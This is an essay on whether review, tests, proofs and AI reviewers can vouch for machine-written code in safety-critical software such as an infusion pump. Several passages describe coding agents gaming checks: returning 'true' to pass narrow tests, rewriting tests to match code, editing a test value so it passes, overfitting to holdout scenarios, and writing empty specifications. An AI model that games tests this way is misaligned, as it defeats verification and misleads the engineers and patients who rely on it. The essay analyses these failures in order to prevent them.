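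ISO 26262 takes a similar position, based on a tool's possible errors. A tool needs no qualification if a malfunction could neither put a fault into a safety-related product nor cause the tool to miss one. Otherwise, the requirement depends on how confident the company can be that a later step would prevent or catch the error. High confidence gives the tool confidence level 1, which also requires no qualification. Medium confidence gives it level 2, and anything lower gives it level 3. A company that has to qualify a tool can use methods such as testing it, assessing how its makers developed it, or collecting evidence from past use.

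A coding agent can introduce faults, so its classification depends on the checks that follow. Cursory review is therefore a problem for the safety case as well as for the software. A carmaker might argue that its agent needs no qualification because engineers review every change. If its records showed that half of all changes were approved without a comment and a third were not reviewed by any human, as at the company that He and colleagues studied, an assessor would have good reason to doubt the claim of high confidence. If the carmaker adds an AI reviewer to take over the checking, that reviewer is also a tool that could fail to detect an error, and the carmaker must justify relying on it too.

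When verification takes most of the time, a coding agent that speeds up only the writing increases output modestly. Suppose a hypothetical change to flight software takes 100 hours, 20 to write and 80 to verify. A team with 1,000 hours a month completes ten changes. If an agent eliminates the writing time but verification takes as long as before, the team completes 12.5. To double its original output, the team would have to cut verification to 50 hours per change, either by automating some of it with tools whose use it can justify or by checking less.

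### Statements on AI-written code

Regulators have published much more about AI inside products, such as a vision system that detects other aircraft, than about AI that writes conventional code for them. EASA's September 2026 paper comes closest to covering coding agents, since it addresses AI-based tools in general, but it doesn't mention code generation. In it, EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and asks whether the role expected of that person is realistic and who remains responsible for the decision. These questions are mainly about users of AI systems, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, but the first applies equally to someone with forty pull requests to approve.

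More specific rules may follow. Waller's presentation *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate piece of work for 2024 to 2027. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its latest AI guidance for comment, covering additional AI techniques and more advanced automation (EASA, 2026). ISO 22440, a draft international standard on AI and functional safety, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. ELISA also lists ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard on AI, as planned for the end of 2026.

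The FAA and FDA appear to have issued nothing comparable on AI-written product code. The principles in the FAA's roadmap for AI safety include treating AI as a tool rather than a human and assigning responsibility clearly. According to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025), an FAA notice barred the agency's staff from citing generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision. The notice had a cancellation date of March 2026 and concerned the agency's internal work, so it sets no rule for manufacturers. But like the tool standards, it distinguishes between using a tool's output and treating that output as proof.

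FDA's older guidance may already apply to coding agents. In 2002 the agency stated that manufacturers must validate any software they use to automate device design or testing. In February 2026 a revised regulation, based on the international standard ISO 13485, replaced the one that guidance was based on, but FDA considers the two substantially similar. It is an open question how a manufacturer would validate an agent whose output can vary between runs.

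Researchers are trying to produce the evidence that certification would need. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, argue that accepting machine-written code with minimal review offers no path to certification under any of the main safety standards. They add formal verification to the process and describe the result as a step towards certification. Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, claim that their pipeline of static checks, tests and simulation can generate code that complies with safety requirements. They demonstrate it on an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Neither group reports that an authority has certified its code.

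### The pump's battery change, step by step

Suppose the maker of the infusion pump puts the low-battery change through this process. An agent has changed 15 to 30 and the alarm test passes, but the change wrongly prevents a pump with twenty-five minutes of charge from starting.

Traceability gives the company its first chance to catch the fault. The request changes the requirement for the warning, so an engineer looks up everything linked to that requirement. The list will include the start-up routine if someone linked it to the same battery setting. But if the routine has only its own requirement ("start treatment with fifteen minutes of charge or more") and no link to the setting, the company has to rely on the next steps to catch the fault.

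In the impact analysis, someone searches for every piece of code that reads the setting. An agent could do this in seconds and would probably be more thorough than a tired engineer. Judging what the search finds is harder. A pump that refuses to start on a weak battery could leave a patient without a continuous drug they depend on while a nurse moves them. An analyst who doesn't know how hospitals use the pump might note the refusal and call it a harmless precaution. The fault would then get through even though the analysis worked as intended.

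Then the company repeats its old tests. If the start-up tests check only that the pump refuses to start with ten minutes of charge and starts with sixty, both pass before and after the change. FDA lists boundary value analysis among the methods for choosing tests, and a tester who follows it would try fourteen and sixteen minutes. The sixteen-minute test now fails, so the company catches the fault unless someone explains the failure away. An agent told to make all the tests pass might change sixteen to thirty-one. An independent tester who still has the original requirement would have grounds to object.

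The independent verifier compares the changed code with the changed requirement. They match, so she confirms the change unless she also examines the impact analysis and knows enough to question it. A manager then signs the release. The required evidence exists and the company has accepted responsibility, but perhaps nobody involved understood what the change would do on a ward.

Under IEC 62304, analysts should ask whether deleting each of the two rate checks interferes with an existing protection against overdose. The first analyst answers that the motor check remains, and the second that the keypad check remains. Both analyses use the last released version as their baseline, and both are correct for that version, which still has both checks. Someone would notice the mistake only by analysing the deletions together, or by redoing the second analysis after the first deletion has entered the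 mainline.

Device makers have some protection because they seldom release software. One impact analysis can cover every change since the last release, so someone sees both deletions in the same list. A careful analyst would probably notice their combined effect among six changes, but three hundred changes make 44,850 pairs, and she would need some way to decide which to examine. Testing the whole pump, from keypad to motor, would avoid the problem. The hazard chain calls for evidence that the protection works, but the standard doesn't specify whether that evidence should come from such a test or from a separate test of each check.

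### How much one reviewer's approval proves

The case against relying on a single reviewer can be set out as an argument:

1. An approval asserts that the change is safe in the system as a whole.
2. To judge this, the approver has to know what the change interacts with.
3. When machines write changes quickly, no single reviewer knows this.
4. Therefore one reviewer's approval is weak evidence that the change is safe.

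Many approvals make a narrower claim than the one in the opening premise. Google's "looks good to me" covers only the code and its author's claims for it. Under the safety standards, an approval may certify only that one document agrees with another. But somebody has to make the broad claim before the pump goes to a hospital. FDA advises manufacturers to determine how even a small change affects the entire software system, since a local edit can have consequences throughout it. The premise therefore holds for the decision to release, but it holds for an ordinary review only if the company has no later step at which someone considers the whole system. Many software companies have no such step.

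Someone has to know what a software change can interact with, but part of that knowledge can be in a design, a record or a set of tests instead of in the approver's head. A tester can run the whole pump without knowing how its parts interact, and a test can reveal an interaction that nobody predicted. But FDA points out that testers can't try every input or every path through any but the simplest program, so they must choose what to test, and knowing the interactions helps them choose. Engineers can also reduce how much anyone has to know. If the design physically prevents the display code from affecting the motor, a reviewer of a display change needn't think about the motor.

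The claim about fast machine-written change has the least direct support. Reviewers fall behind in the invented model of 200 modules, and commented reviews have not kept pace with output, but no study has tested what reviewers of safety-critical code know about the systems they approve. The software in a pump may be small enough for one engineer to know well, and the need for verification slows changes to it. Large systems were too big for any one person to understand long before AI, so the claim may hold for them even without fast change. A safer claim is that faster change makes the assigned reviewer less likely to know the relevant interaction, though nobody has measured by how much.

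Even with these weaker premises, the conclusion mostly stands, and a calculation shows what "weak" means. An approval is evidence of safety to the extent that the reviewer would have refused a dangerous change. Suppose 2 percent of changes contain a harmful interaction. The reviewer approves 95 percent of the safe ones, and she notices 30 percent of the harmful interactions, so she approves the other 70 percent. The share of approved changes that contain one is then

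(0.02 × 0.70) / (0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 1.5 percent

Her approval has reduced the risk from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. If she knew the system well enough to notice 80 percent of such interactions, the risk would fall to about 0.4 percent. All these rates are made up, and the calculation covers only harmful interactions. She may be excellent at finding a wrong condition or an unhandled case in the changed lines, and her approval would then be good evidence that the change has no such errors.

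If two reviewers each have a 30 percent chance of noticing a problem, the earlier figure of a 49 percent chance that both miss it holds only if they notice things independently. If both read only the diff, they will tend to miss the same interactions, and the figure will stay closer to the 70 percent for a single reviewer. A second reviewer adds more if she knows a different part of the system or checks the impact analysis instead of rereading the code.

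### The compiler objection

Programmers don't read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their source code, yet they have trusted their lives to aircraft that run on such instructions. Perhaps the source code that an agent writes is becoming like those instructions, something nobody needs to understand. On this view, engineers should spend their effort on requirements and tests.

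One reply is that engineers test the compiler's output rather than simply trusting the compiler. Under DO-178C, they usually don't qualify the compiler. They run their tests on the compiled program, and once the program has been successfully verified, the compiler is considered acceptable for that program. At level A, they must do more wherever the compiler adds instructions that they can't trace to the source code. So the comparison supports leaving code unread only where verification is thorough, which is the condition that EASA sets for AI tools.

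A more important difference is that a compiler starts from source code, while an agent starts from a request in English. The programming language defines, with a few known exceptions, what the source code must do, so engineers can judge whether the compiler translated it correctly. An engineer who understands the source can also predict how the program will behave without reading the compiled instructions. A request in English leaves most of the behaviour open. The agent decides the rest, and its decisions exist only in the code, so there may be nobody who knows what they were if nobody reads it.

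Defenders of the objection can answer that requirements could become as precise as source code. To some extent they already have in aviation, where engineers draw up detailed models of a system and let a code generator turn them into source code. If the company has qualified the generator, it can claim credit for code checks it no longer performs, as AdaCore discusses. This is probably the best case for leaving source code unread. But someone must write and understand the model, and the company must either qualify the generator or verify its output. The engineers still understand how the system works, but through the model instead of the code.

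Even a perfect tool would not have made the pump safe. The request was to give the warning at thirty minutes, and the agent did that by changing 15 to 30. The compiler translated the result without an error. Preventing the fault would have required a request that mentioned the start-up routine, written by someone who knew that the routine read the same setting.

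## Whether tests, proofs and AI reviewers can replace a reviewer who understands

Some teams whose reviewers can't keep up with machine-written code have stopped relying on human reviewers, rather than producing code more slowly or giving the reviewers more help. Newman and colleagues put StrongDM and OpenAI at this end of the debate. The Debian operating-system project and the security organisation OWASP, whose guidelines require a person to review every pull request, are at the other end.

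### The case for code that nobody reads

In July 2025, the security software company StrongDM set up a three-person AI team whose rules forbid people to write or review code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, its technology chief traces this approach to a model released in October 2024 (McCarthy, 2026). Before then, agents that worked on a program for a long time piled up mistakes until the program collapsed. With the new model, long runs began to improve programs instead.

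The agents still didn't get far without tests, and once they had tests, they took shortcuts. A function that always returns "true" passes any narrow test that expects "true". An agent could also rewrite a test to match the code, because both were in the same codebase. The team therefore switched to "scenarios", which describe a user doing a whole task, and often stored them outside the codebase. A language model judges the results, and the team measures what share of the runs would probably satisfy the user. The team also built working copies of the outside services its software depends on, such as Slack and Google Docs, so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour and try out failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

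StrongDM's *Techniques* compares source code to the numbers inside a trained AI model. People check whether a model works by looking at what it does, not by reading those numbers.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a larger experiment at OpenAI. Over five months from August 2025, three engineers, later seven, had the company's coding agent, Codex, build an internal product of about a million lines. They wrote none of the code and merged about 1,500 pull requests. Human review is optional. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they all approve it. Few checks can block a merge, because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

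These practices have serious arguments in their favor. Reading code is slow. At Fagan's pace of 150 lines an hour, reading a million lines carefully once would take about 6,700 hours, and three engineers work only about 2,600 hours in five months. Judging by the review comments at Microsoft, reading also finds few faults, while a machine can rerun the program after every change. A reviewer's knowledge goes out of date, but an agent can read the current code each time. Lopopolo's team keeps its designs, plans and decisions in the codebase because an agent can't use anything that exists only in someone's head. This should reduce intent debt. The team also limits how edits can interact by dividing the product into layers and using automated checks to reject any code that depends on a layer it shouldn't.

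Neither account shows that faults are rare. McCarthy gives no failure rate. Lopopolo's product had hundreds of internal users and some outside testers. His team's engineers spent every Friday cleaning up after the agents until they automated the cleanup. He writes that merging with so few checks would be irresponsible in a team that produced less, and that his team doesn't yet know how such a codebase holds up over years. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the approach inverts how we assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't equipped for it.

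The argument also depends on cheap corrections, and the maker of an infusion pump may first learn of a bad merge from an injury.

### What a passing test leaves open

Teams often judge their tests by coverage, the share of a program's lines that at least one test runs. Low coverage is a warning, because a test can't find a fault in a line it never runs. High coverage is less informative, because coverage counts only the lines that exist and can't reveal that a necessary one is missing. Suppose the pump's code for setting the rate has 200 lines, and the tests run all of them. Two developers then delete the two rate checks, ten lines in total, and the tests for those checks. The remaining tests run all 190 remaining lines, so coverage is still 100 percent, but the pump has lost its limit.

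A stricter method, mutation testing, breaks the program on purpose and counts how often a test fails. It can still mislead when two checks block the same error. If the tool removes only the keypad check, the motor check still stops a rate of 1,000, so a test of the whole pump passes. The tool then reports that no test failed without the keypad check, which might encourage somebody to delete it. The tool would have to remove both checks at once to reveal the danger, and a large program has far too many pairs of lines to try them all.

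The low-battery fault, by contrast, got past the tests because nobody had written down that a pump with twenty-five minutes of charge must start. It always had started, so nobody thought of this as a requirement. Interacting edits often damage behaviour that nobody thought to test. An agent that writes tests from the request is likely to miss the same requirement, because the request covers only the warning.

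StrongDM's scenarios would be better at catching the deleted rate checks, because an agent that deletes a check can't also delete the scenario that tests it. But someone would first have to think of the mistake the check guards against, such as a nurse typing 1,000 instead of 100, and write a scenario for it.

Running a program many times without a failure can show that frequent failures are unlikely, including ones nobody thought of. If a program fails in a share p of its uses, the chance that it passes n random runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After 100,000 runs without a failure, a company can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000. That would be excellent for a messaging service, but a pump that gives a million treatments a year could still fail in up to 30 of them. The calculation also assumes that the runs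 are a random sample of real use, which made-up scenarios are not, and the company has to start counting again whenever the code changes.

McCarthy compares the scenarios hidden from the agents to the holdout data that AI developers keep out of training to test a model fairly. But under StrongDM's *The Principles*, the agents keep working until the holdout scenarios pass. If the agents get feedback from those scenarios on every attempt, the scenarios gradually become ordinary tests that the agents have learned to pass.

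### A port with a million checks

Tests are most convincing when something already defines the right answer. The best example so far is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers had written 535,496 lines of it in the programming language Zig, and mistakes in handling memory caused crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Sumner, had Claude translate the whole program into Rust in 11 days, which he estimates would have taken three engineers a year by hand (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026). Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is describing his own employer's product.

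Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one wrote the translation, two looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. Bun's tests were in a third language, so they worked on both the old and new versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. In the first full run, 972 of roughly 4,200 test files had failures. Two AI reviewers had already checked every line, but the agents hadn't been allowed to compile the code as they wrote it. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that none had been skipped.

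By July he knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, or about one for every 28,000 lines of the original, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one place, the Zig program added a file to a list and checked the result in a single statement. Rust leaves that kind of check, including any step inside it, out of the released version of a program, so the port added the file in the developers' own version but not in the released one.

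One of the 19 was an interaction between edits. An agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the old program used 2,048, which cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects hit that limit. The smaller value also exposed a counting mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code, where the larger value had kept it from causing harm. More than a million checks had missed this combination.

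Still, 19 known faults is few for a change of this size. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has used the port since 17 June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found signs of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code. The stable release followed on 20 August, according to *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026).

The port was an unusually favourable case, though. Whenever an agent was unsure what the program should do, it could check the old program. Sumner also understood the old code, and because the translation kept its structure, his knowledge carried over. He watched the agents for most of the 11 days, corrected their instructions and read much of the new code side by side with the original. So the port is weak evidence for merging code that nobody has read.

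Later changes to Bun can't be copied from an old version. In the critical post *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a long-time user, counts 15,800 edits in a month from the project's bot account and 790 from Sumner, with more than 5,000 pull requests open. He also lists the release dates the project announced and missed. The delays suggest that translating the program was easier than finishing it, though they don't show that the code is bad.

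### Checks that fail together

A company that gives up human review can add more checks instead, and several imperfect checks can be very effective if they miss different faults. Engineers had hoped to make critical systems safer in this way, by having separate teams write the same program and using the answer that most versions gave. If the versions failed independently, two would seldom be wrong at once. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions do fail independently.

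Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately, using the same specification. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and most of the others gave the right answer more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 130 joint failures.

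A later analysis of the faults found that programs with quite different mistakes could still fail on the same input, because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. The experiment shows that multiplying the versions' failure rates together can make a system look much safer than it is. Extra versions may still help, since most failures affected only one version. The experiment used students and one small program.

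If 27 people who never met made overlapping mistakes, the mistakes of one model that writes the code, the tests and the review will probably overlap more. Suppose each of the three steps misses 20 percent of faults. If the misses are independent, all three steps miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of faults. But suppose half of each step's misses, or 10 percent of all faults, come from the same misreading of the request. All three steps miss those faults, so at least 10 percent get through, more than twelve times the 0.8 percent. Adding a fourth and fifth reviewer built on the same model would bring the figure closer to 10 percent but never below it.

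Teams can reduce the overlap. Sumner's AI reviewers saw none of the author's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. This should catch slips and weak excuses, and he gives examples of serious memory faults they found. But it doesn't change what the model learned in training, and it may also leave the reviewer without the context it needs. In those examples, the reviewer saw only the diff, as human reviewers usually do, and the pump's start-up routine wasn't in the diff.

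Using a model from another company probably helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. StrongDM's copies of outside services carry a similar risk. If an agent misunderstands how Slack behaves, and the same misunderstanding goes into both the product and the copy of Slack, every scenario passes. People can also misread a request in the same way, so adding a human reviewer doesn't guarantee independence. But a person and a model seem less likely to make the same mistake than two copies of one model.

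### Proofs and contracts

A test covers one run of a program, while a formal proof covers every possible run. The proof shows that the code satisfies a specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the program must do. A program called a proof checker verifies each step. The checker can be small enough for experts to examine thoroughly, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. This is a great advantage when the author is a language model. A wrong review can persuade a reader if it sounds plausible, but the checker should reject a wrong proof however plausible it looks.

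In a large program, engineers divide the specification into contracts, one for each component. A contract states what the component may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. Contracts for the pump might read:

- Keypad: whatever number the nurse types, the rate sent to the motor is at most 300.
- Motor: if the rate received is at most 300, the motor delivers exactly that rate.

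Together these guarantee that the pump never delivers more than 300. If a developer deletes the keypad check, the keypad no longer satisfies its contract, and the proof fails straight away. It doesn't matter that the motor code still has its own check, or what her colleague is doing that week. He can delete the motor check, because the keypad contract makes it unnecessary, and the limit survives. (If the designers wanted the second check in case the electronics corrupt the rate on its way to the motor, they would have to put that in the contract too.)

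Contracts also make large systems more manageable. The imaginary system of 200 modules had 19,900 pairs that might interact. With contracts, a tool checks each module only against its own contract and those of the modules it uses. If a change stays within its module's contract, only that module needs a new proof. If the contract itself has to change, the tool can list every module whose proof no longer works. A change impact analysis tries to find roughly the same list by searching.

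Engineers can sometimes check a merge without a written specification. Sousa and colleagues' conditions compare the merged program with its earlier versions, so a tool that proves those conditions would reject the two deletions even if nobody had written down the limit.

The low-battery change shows that a proof can't settle which contract is right. Suppose the start-up contract requires treatment to begin if the charge is above the low-battery setting. Changing the setting from 15 to 30 doesn't violate that contract, so the proof succeeds even though the pump no longer starts with 20 minutes of charge. If the contract instead requires treatment to begin with 15 minutes of charge or more, the proof fails and the company finds the fault. Both contracts describe the old pump about equally well. To choose between them, whoever writes the contract has to know what a nurse needs the pump to do.

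Proofs also rest on assumptions about everything outside them. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe a proof that 8,700 lines of code at the core of an operating system meet their specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools, and assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some 600 lines of lower-level code worked correctly. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) traced 16 bugs in three systems with formal proofs to false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code. A company that verifies only its most critical components creates many such boundaries, where faults can remain despite the proofs.

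AI is making proofs much easier to produce. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 percent in a verified form of Rust, and 27 percent in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use. Models have improved a lot since then, so these rates are probably out of date. However, most of the tasks were small, and every one came with its specification. In a real project, somebody has to write the specification too. If an agent writes it, the agent can demand so little that almost any code satisfies it, which is equivalent to the trick of returning "true".

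I therefore expect proofs to replace much of a reviewer's checking before they replace her understanding. She could stop reading code whose contract she trusts, but someone would still have to understand the contract.

### What AI reviewers catch

An AI reviewer doesn't need a specification, and it can search every file in seconds. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI tools reviewed 84 percent of pull requests by the end of the study. The best evidence on how such a tool affects human workload comes from GitHub, which released an AI reviewer called Copilot in February 2025. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) compared 689 open-source maintainers who began using it with 1,902 who didn't. Maintainers decide what enters a project.

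After adopting Copilot as a reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10 percent more pull requests and dealt with about 14 percent more comments on each. People submitted many more changes in the first month, perhaps because they expected quick feedback, but then submitted fewer than the comparison group. Submissions from automated accounts kept rising. Among the changes Copilot reviewed, human-written ones merged slightly faster than changes it didn't review, and those from automated accounts merged more slowly. The speed advantage shrank for larger changes.

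Maintainers chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have done so because they expected more work. Nearly all the automated accounts were older bots that follow fixed rules, such as those that update libraries, so the results may not apply to coding agents. But the results fit the survey by Newman and colleagues, in which people who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up. Xu and colleagues didn't measure how many faults Copilot caught, so merges may have been faster because reviews were better or because reviewers were more trusting.

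Many changes written by agents are reviewed only by AI. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in open-source projects. Sixty-one percent had no review at all, and 59 percent of the rest had reviews only from AI. In projects with both agent-written and human-written changes, however, their figures imply that people took part in reviewing the two at similar rates, about 30 percent of agents' pull requests and 31 percent of human ones. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2 percent on human-written changes.

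Measurements of how many faults AI reviewers find come largely from companies that sell these tools. In 2025 Greptile tested five tools on 50 pull requests with known bugs from large open-source projects, and reported that its own tool came first with 82 percent of the bugs caught. Copilot caught 54 percent and the weakest tool 6 percent. Later that year a competitor, Augment, used the same pull requests with a revised list of the problems in them. Augment's own tool came first with 55 percent, while Greptile's found 45 percent, down from 82 percent in Greptile's own test, and Copilot found 34 percent. Newer tools may do considerably better, but these results give no basis for treating a change as proven safe when an AI reviewer finds no faults in it.

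They also don't show how well AI reviewers find interactions between edits. Xu and colleagues expect such tools to have trouble with dependencies between modules and with unwritten design goals. Dependencies should get easier to handle as models improve and read more of the codebase. A good AI reviewer today might well find that the pump's start-up routine uses the low-battery setting, which the human reviewer missed.

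Unwritten design goals are harder to find, because reading more code may not reveal them. An AI reviewer that notices the pump's refusal to start can report it to an engineer who knows how hospitals use the pump. If the reviewer can approve the change on its own, it could repeat the analyst's mistake of treating the refusal as a harmless precaution, and the codebase may contain nothing that would reveal the error.

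## Ways to keep human understanding level with the code

An AI reviewer can report that the pump now won't start on a weak battery, but an engineer still has to know why that matters. In the hypothetical 200-module system, a reviewer could keep such knowledge current only while ten or fewer modules changed each week. A company can help people keep up by slowing the changes or by organising the work so that each person has less to follow. Either way, it needs a way to check whether they have kept up.

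### Limits on open changes and on size

Suppose the pump company allows only one open change to its dosing code at a time, and counts a change as open once someone starts work on it. The developer who wants to delete the motor's rate check has to wait until his colleague's deletion of the keypad check is merged. He then sees that the keypad check, which would have made the motor check unnecessary, is gone, so he keeps the motor check. The limit prevents the fault even if no test covers it. If the company counted only submitted pull requests, he could prepare his deletion from an old copy of the code that still had the keypad check, and submit it when his turn came.

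With a limit of one open change at a time and a day for each, the team completes five changes a week instead of the ten it made before. It can get back to ten only by finishing each change in half a day. Reviewers will be under pressure to approve, because every approval lets somebody start the next change. So although a limit on open changes reduces conflicts, it may make reviewers understand less. To protect understanding, the team would have to limit how many changes it merges in a week, however quickly it finishes each one. There seems to be no trial of either kind of limit with coding agents.

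Some open-source projects set softer limits on pull requests. Under the Autoware Foundation's *AI contribution policy*, which covers software for self-driving vehicles, contributors should open only as many pull requests as they can see through to the merge. The stated reason is that AI makes it easy to produce many requests at once, while the project's capacity to review them hasn't grown. The policy sets no number and exempts approved bots.

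Some projects limit the size of changes because reviewers can't follow very large ones. Autoware's contributors must keep each pull request small enough for a person to understand and discuss, unless the maintainers agree that there is no other way. Before starting an agent, they should also decide how much to change, rather than submit whatever a single run produces. The maintainers of webpack, a tool for building websites, advise newcomers to begin with small contributions that they can fully understand.

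Smaller changes are easier to read, but splitting a change also creates more changes that can conflict. In Ogenrwot and Businge's sample, a 25-line change had a nearly 30 percent risk of a textual conflict. If someone split it into twelve small changes, each with an independent 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one conflict would be 1 − 0.9¹² = 72 percent. The real figure is probably lower, because parts of one change aren't independent and small changes may merge sooner. In Newman and colleagues' survey, only 11 percent of reviewers put blocking oversized changes among the two measures that helped most. No size limit would have stopped the low-battery change, which was one line long.

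### Owners and stable interfaces

When everyone reviews a little of everything, everyone may fall behind on every part. Giving each module an owner who must approve every change to it solves this, as long as the owner can keep up with the changes. The four imaginary reviewers with 50 modules each could keep up. Owners can also ignore much of what happens outside their modules if the interfaces between modules rarely change.

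In the pump, the alarm and the start-up routine share one battery setting, which makes that setting part of the interface between them. If the company gave each its own setting, the alarm's owner could raise the warning time without affecting when the pump starts. But if the company later switched to a battery that drains faster, somebody would have to remember to change both settings. Stable interfaces often have this kind of drawback, because developers keep duplicates and old versions in the code to avoid disrupting the modules that depend on them.

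The evidence that code owners help is indirect. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewer expertise was one of the factors associated with software quality after release. The link may not be causal, since well-run projects may have both expert reviewers and few defects. Ownership also means that reviews are delayed when an owner is busy and knowledge is lost when one leaves.

Engineers who own different parts of the code still need a way to find each other. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) defines collective understanding as a group's capacity to hold different knowledge among its members, locate and combine that knowledge, and renew it as members come and go. By this definition, if one engineer knows the alarm and another knows the start-up routine, their company doesn't yet understand the battery code collectively unless the first engineer can find out that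 she should ask the second.

### A reviewer from the other side

The company can require the owners of both modules to approve any change to something the modules share. Aviation and automotive standards already require independent checks, but an independent checker may know nothing about the other module. This rule also requires the second reviewer to know that module.

Suppose the four owners receive 40 changes a week, and a quarter of these touch an interface. The rule adds 10 readings, for a total of 50, compared with the 120 needed if six reviewers each learned half the system. But the four owners can manage only 40 readings a week between them, so the company must either appoint a fifth owner or slow down to 32 changes a week.

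With the made-up rates used earlier, if the second reviewer knows the affected code instead of only the changed code, the share of harmful interactions that both reviewers miss falls from 49 to 14 percent. The best real example is probably still Naur's compiler, where members of group A instantly saw problems in group B's additions that group B had missed.

The rule works only if a person or tool recognises that a change crosses an interface. For the low-battery change, a tool could search for every module that reads the setting and notify the modules' owners, though it would miss dependencies that are less visible.

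### Written intent before code

An agent may have no reasons to give a reviewer for a change it wrote. A company can avoid some of this intent debt by having a person write down the purpose of a change before the agent starts. For the pump, the note might read: "Warn nurses thirty minutes before the battery runs out, so they have time to find a charger. Nothing else about the pump should change." The person who writes this doesn't need to know about the start-up routine. If a reviewer or a tool later finds that the pump won't start with twenty-five minutes of charge, the note's second sentence shows that this is a fault.

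Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) recommend something similar in *Position*, a paper on how much people must understand to oversee AI. Before giving substantial help, a system would ask its user to state the goal, constraints and main assumptions. They expect this to preserve the mental structure the user needs to work out later what went wrong.

Several open-source projects want contributors to describe or document their changes themselves. The *AI/LLM tool policy* of PROJ, a library for converting map coordinates, strongly recommends that contributors write their own pull request descriptions, to ensure that they have reviewed and understood the work. The digital-rights group EFF requires human-written comments and documentation. Autoware asks contributors to state how they generated the change, what they personally reviewed and what they tested. None of these policies reports a measured effect,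 but a quarter of respondents to the survey by Newman and colleagues considered more information about intent one of the two most helpful measures.

A note takes a few minutes to write but much longer to keep accurate. According to Amazon, one of its recent website incidents happened because an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that none of the incidents it reviewed involved AI-written code. A wrong record can be worse than none, especially when agents read it many times a day. Notes attached to a single change are safer in this respect than a general guide, because they only explain what someone wanted when the change was made.

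People can also turn the note into a formality. Lin and colleagues warn that users give generic answers when a system asks the same questions every time, and that users have good reason to do this if their employer rewards speed. Lin and colleagues suggest asking questions specific to the task, and only when the task is new, uncertain or high-stakes.

### One person who understands each change

Storey suggests that a team might require at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before release. This rule addresses cases where the person who submits a change knows no more about it than the reviewer.

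Some organisations have adopted a version of this rule. Debian's developers voted on the use of AI in August 2026, and the winning option encourages but doesn't require contributors to disclose AI assistance, according to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*. Under that option, Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) expects contributors to "understand, review, test, and, where appropriate, modify" AI output before using it. It doesn't call for a second reader. Two of the losing options would also have expected contributors to be able to justify or defend their changes. Supporters of a ban, which also lost, argued that newcomers who depend on AI don't learn how Debian works and so can't replace experienced developers who burn out.

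Autoware more strictly requires contributors to read every line they submit and be able to explain any part in their own words, without AI, when a reviewer asks. A pull request breaks the rules if it appears to be unreviewed AI output and its author can't explain it, and maintainers may close it without a detailed review. Home Assistant, a home-automation project, also expects contributors to be able to explain every change. OWASP's guidelines, as Newman and colleagues describe them, require a person to review every pull request, but a reviewer could do that without understanding much of the code.

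Such rules are becoming more common among popular projects, though most still have none. Rahman and colleagues cite Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories they examined. Of these policies, 74 percent required human involvement. Rahman and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues, who associate such policies with more disclosure and richer discussion during review. Nobody appears to have tested whether contributors understand their code better as a result.

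A company that strictly enforced the rule would lose much of the speed it gained from agents, because careful reading at Fagan's pace could take about half of each developer's working time.

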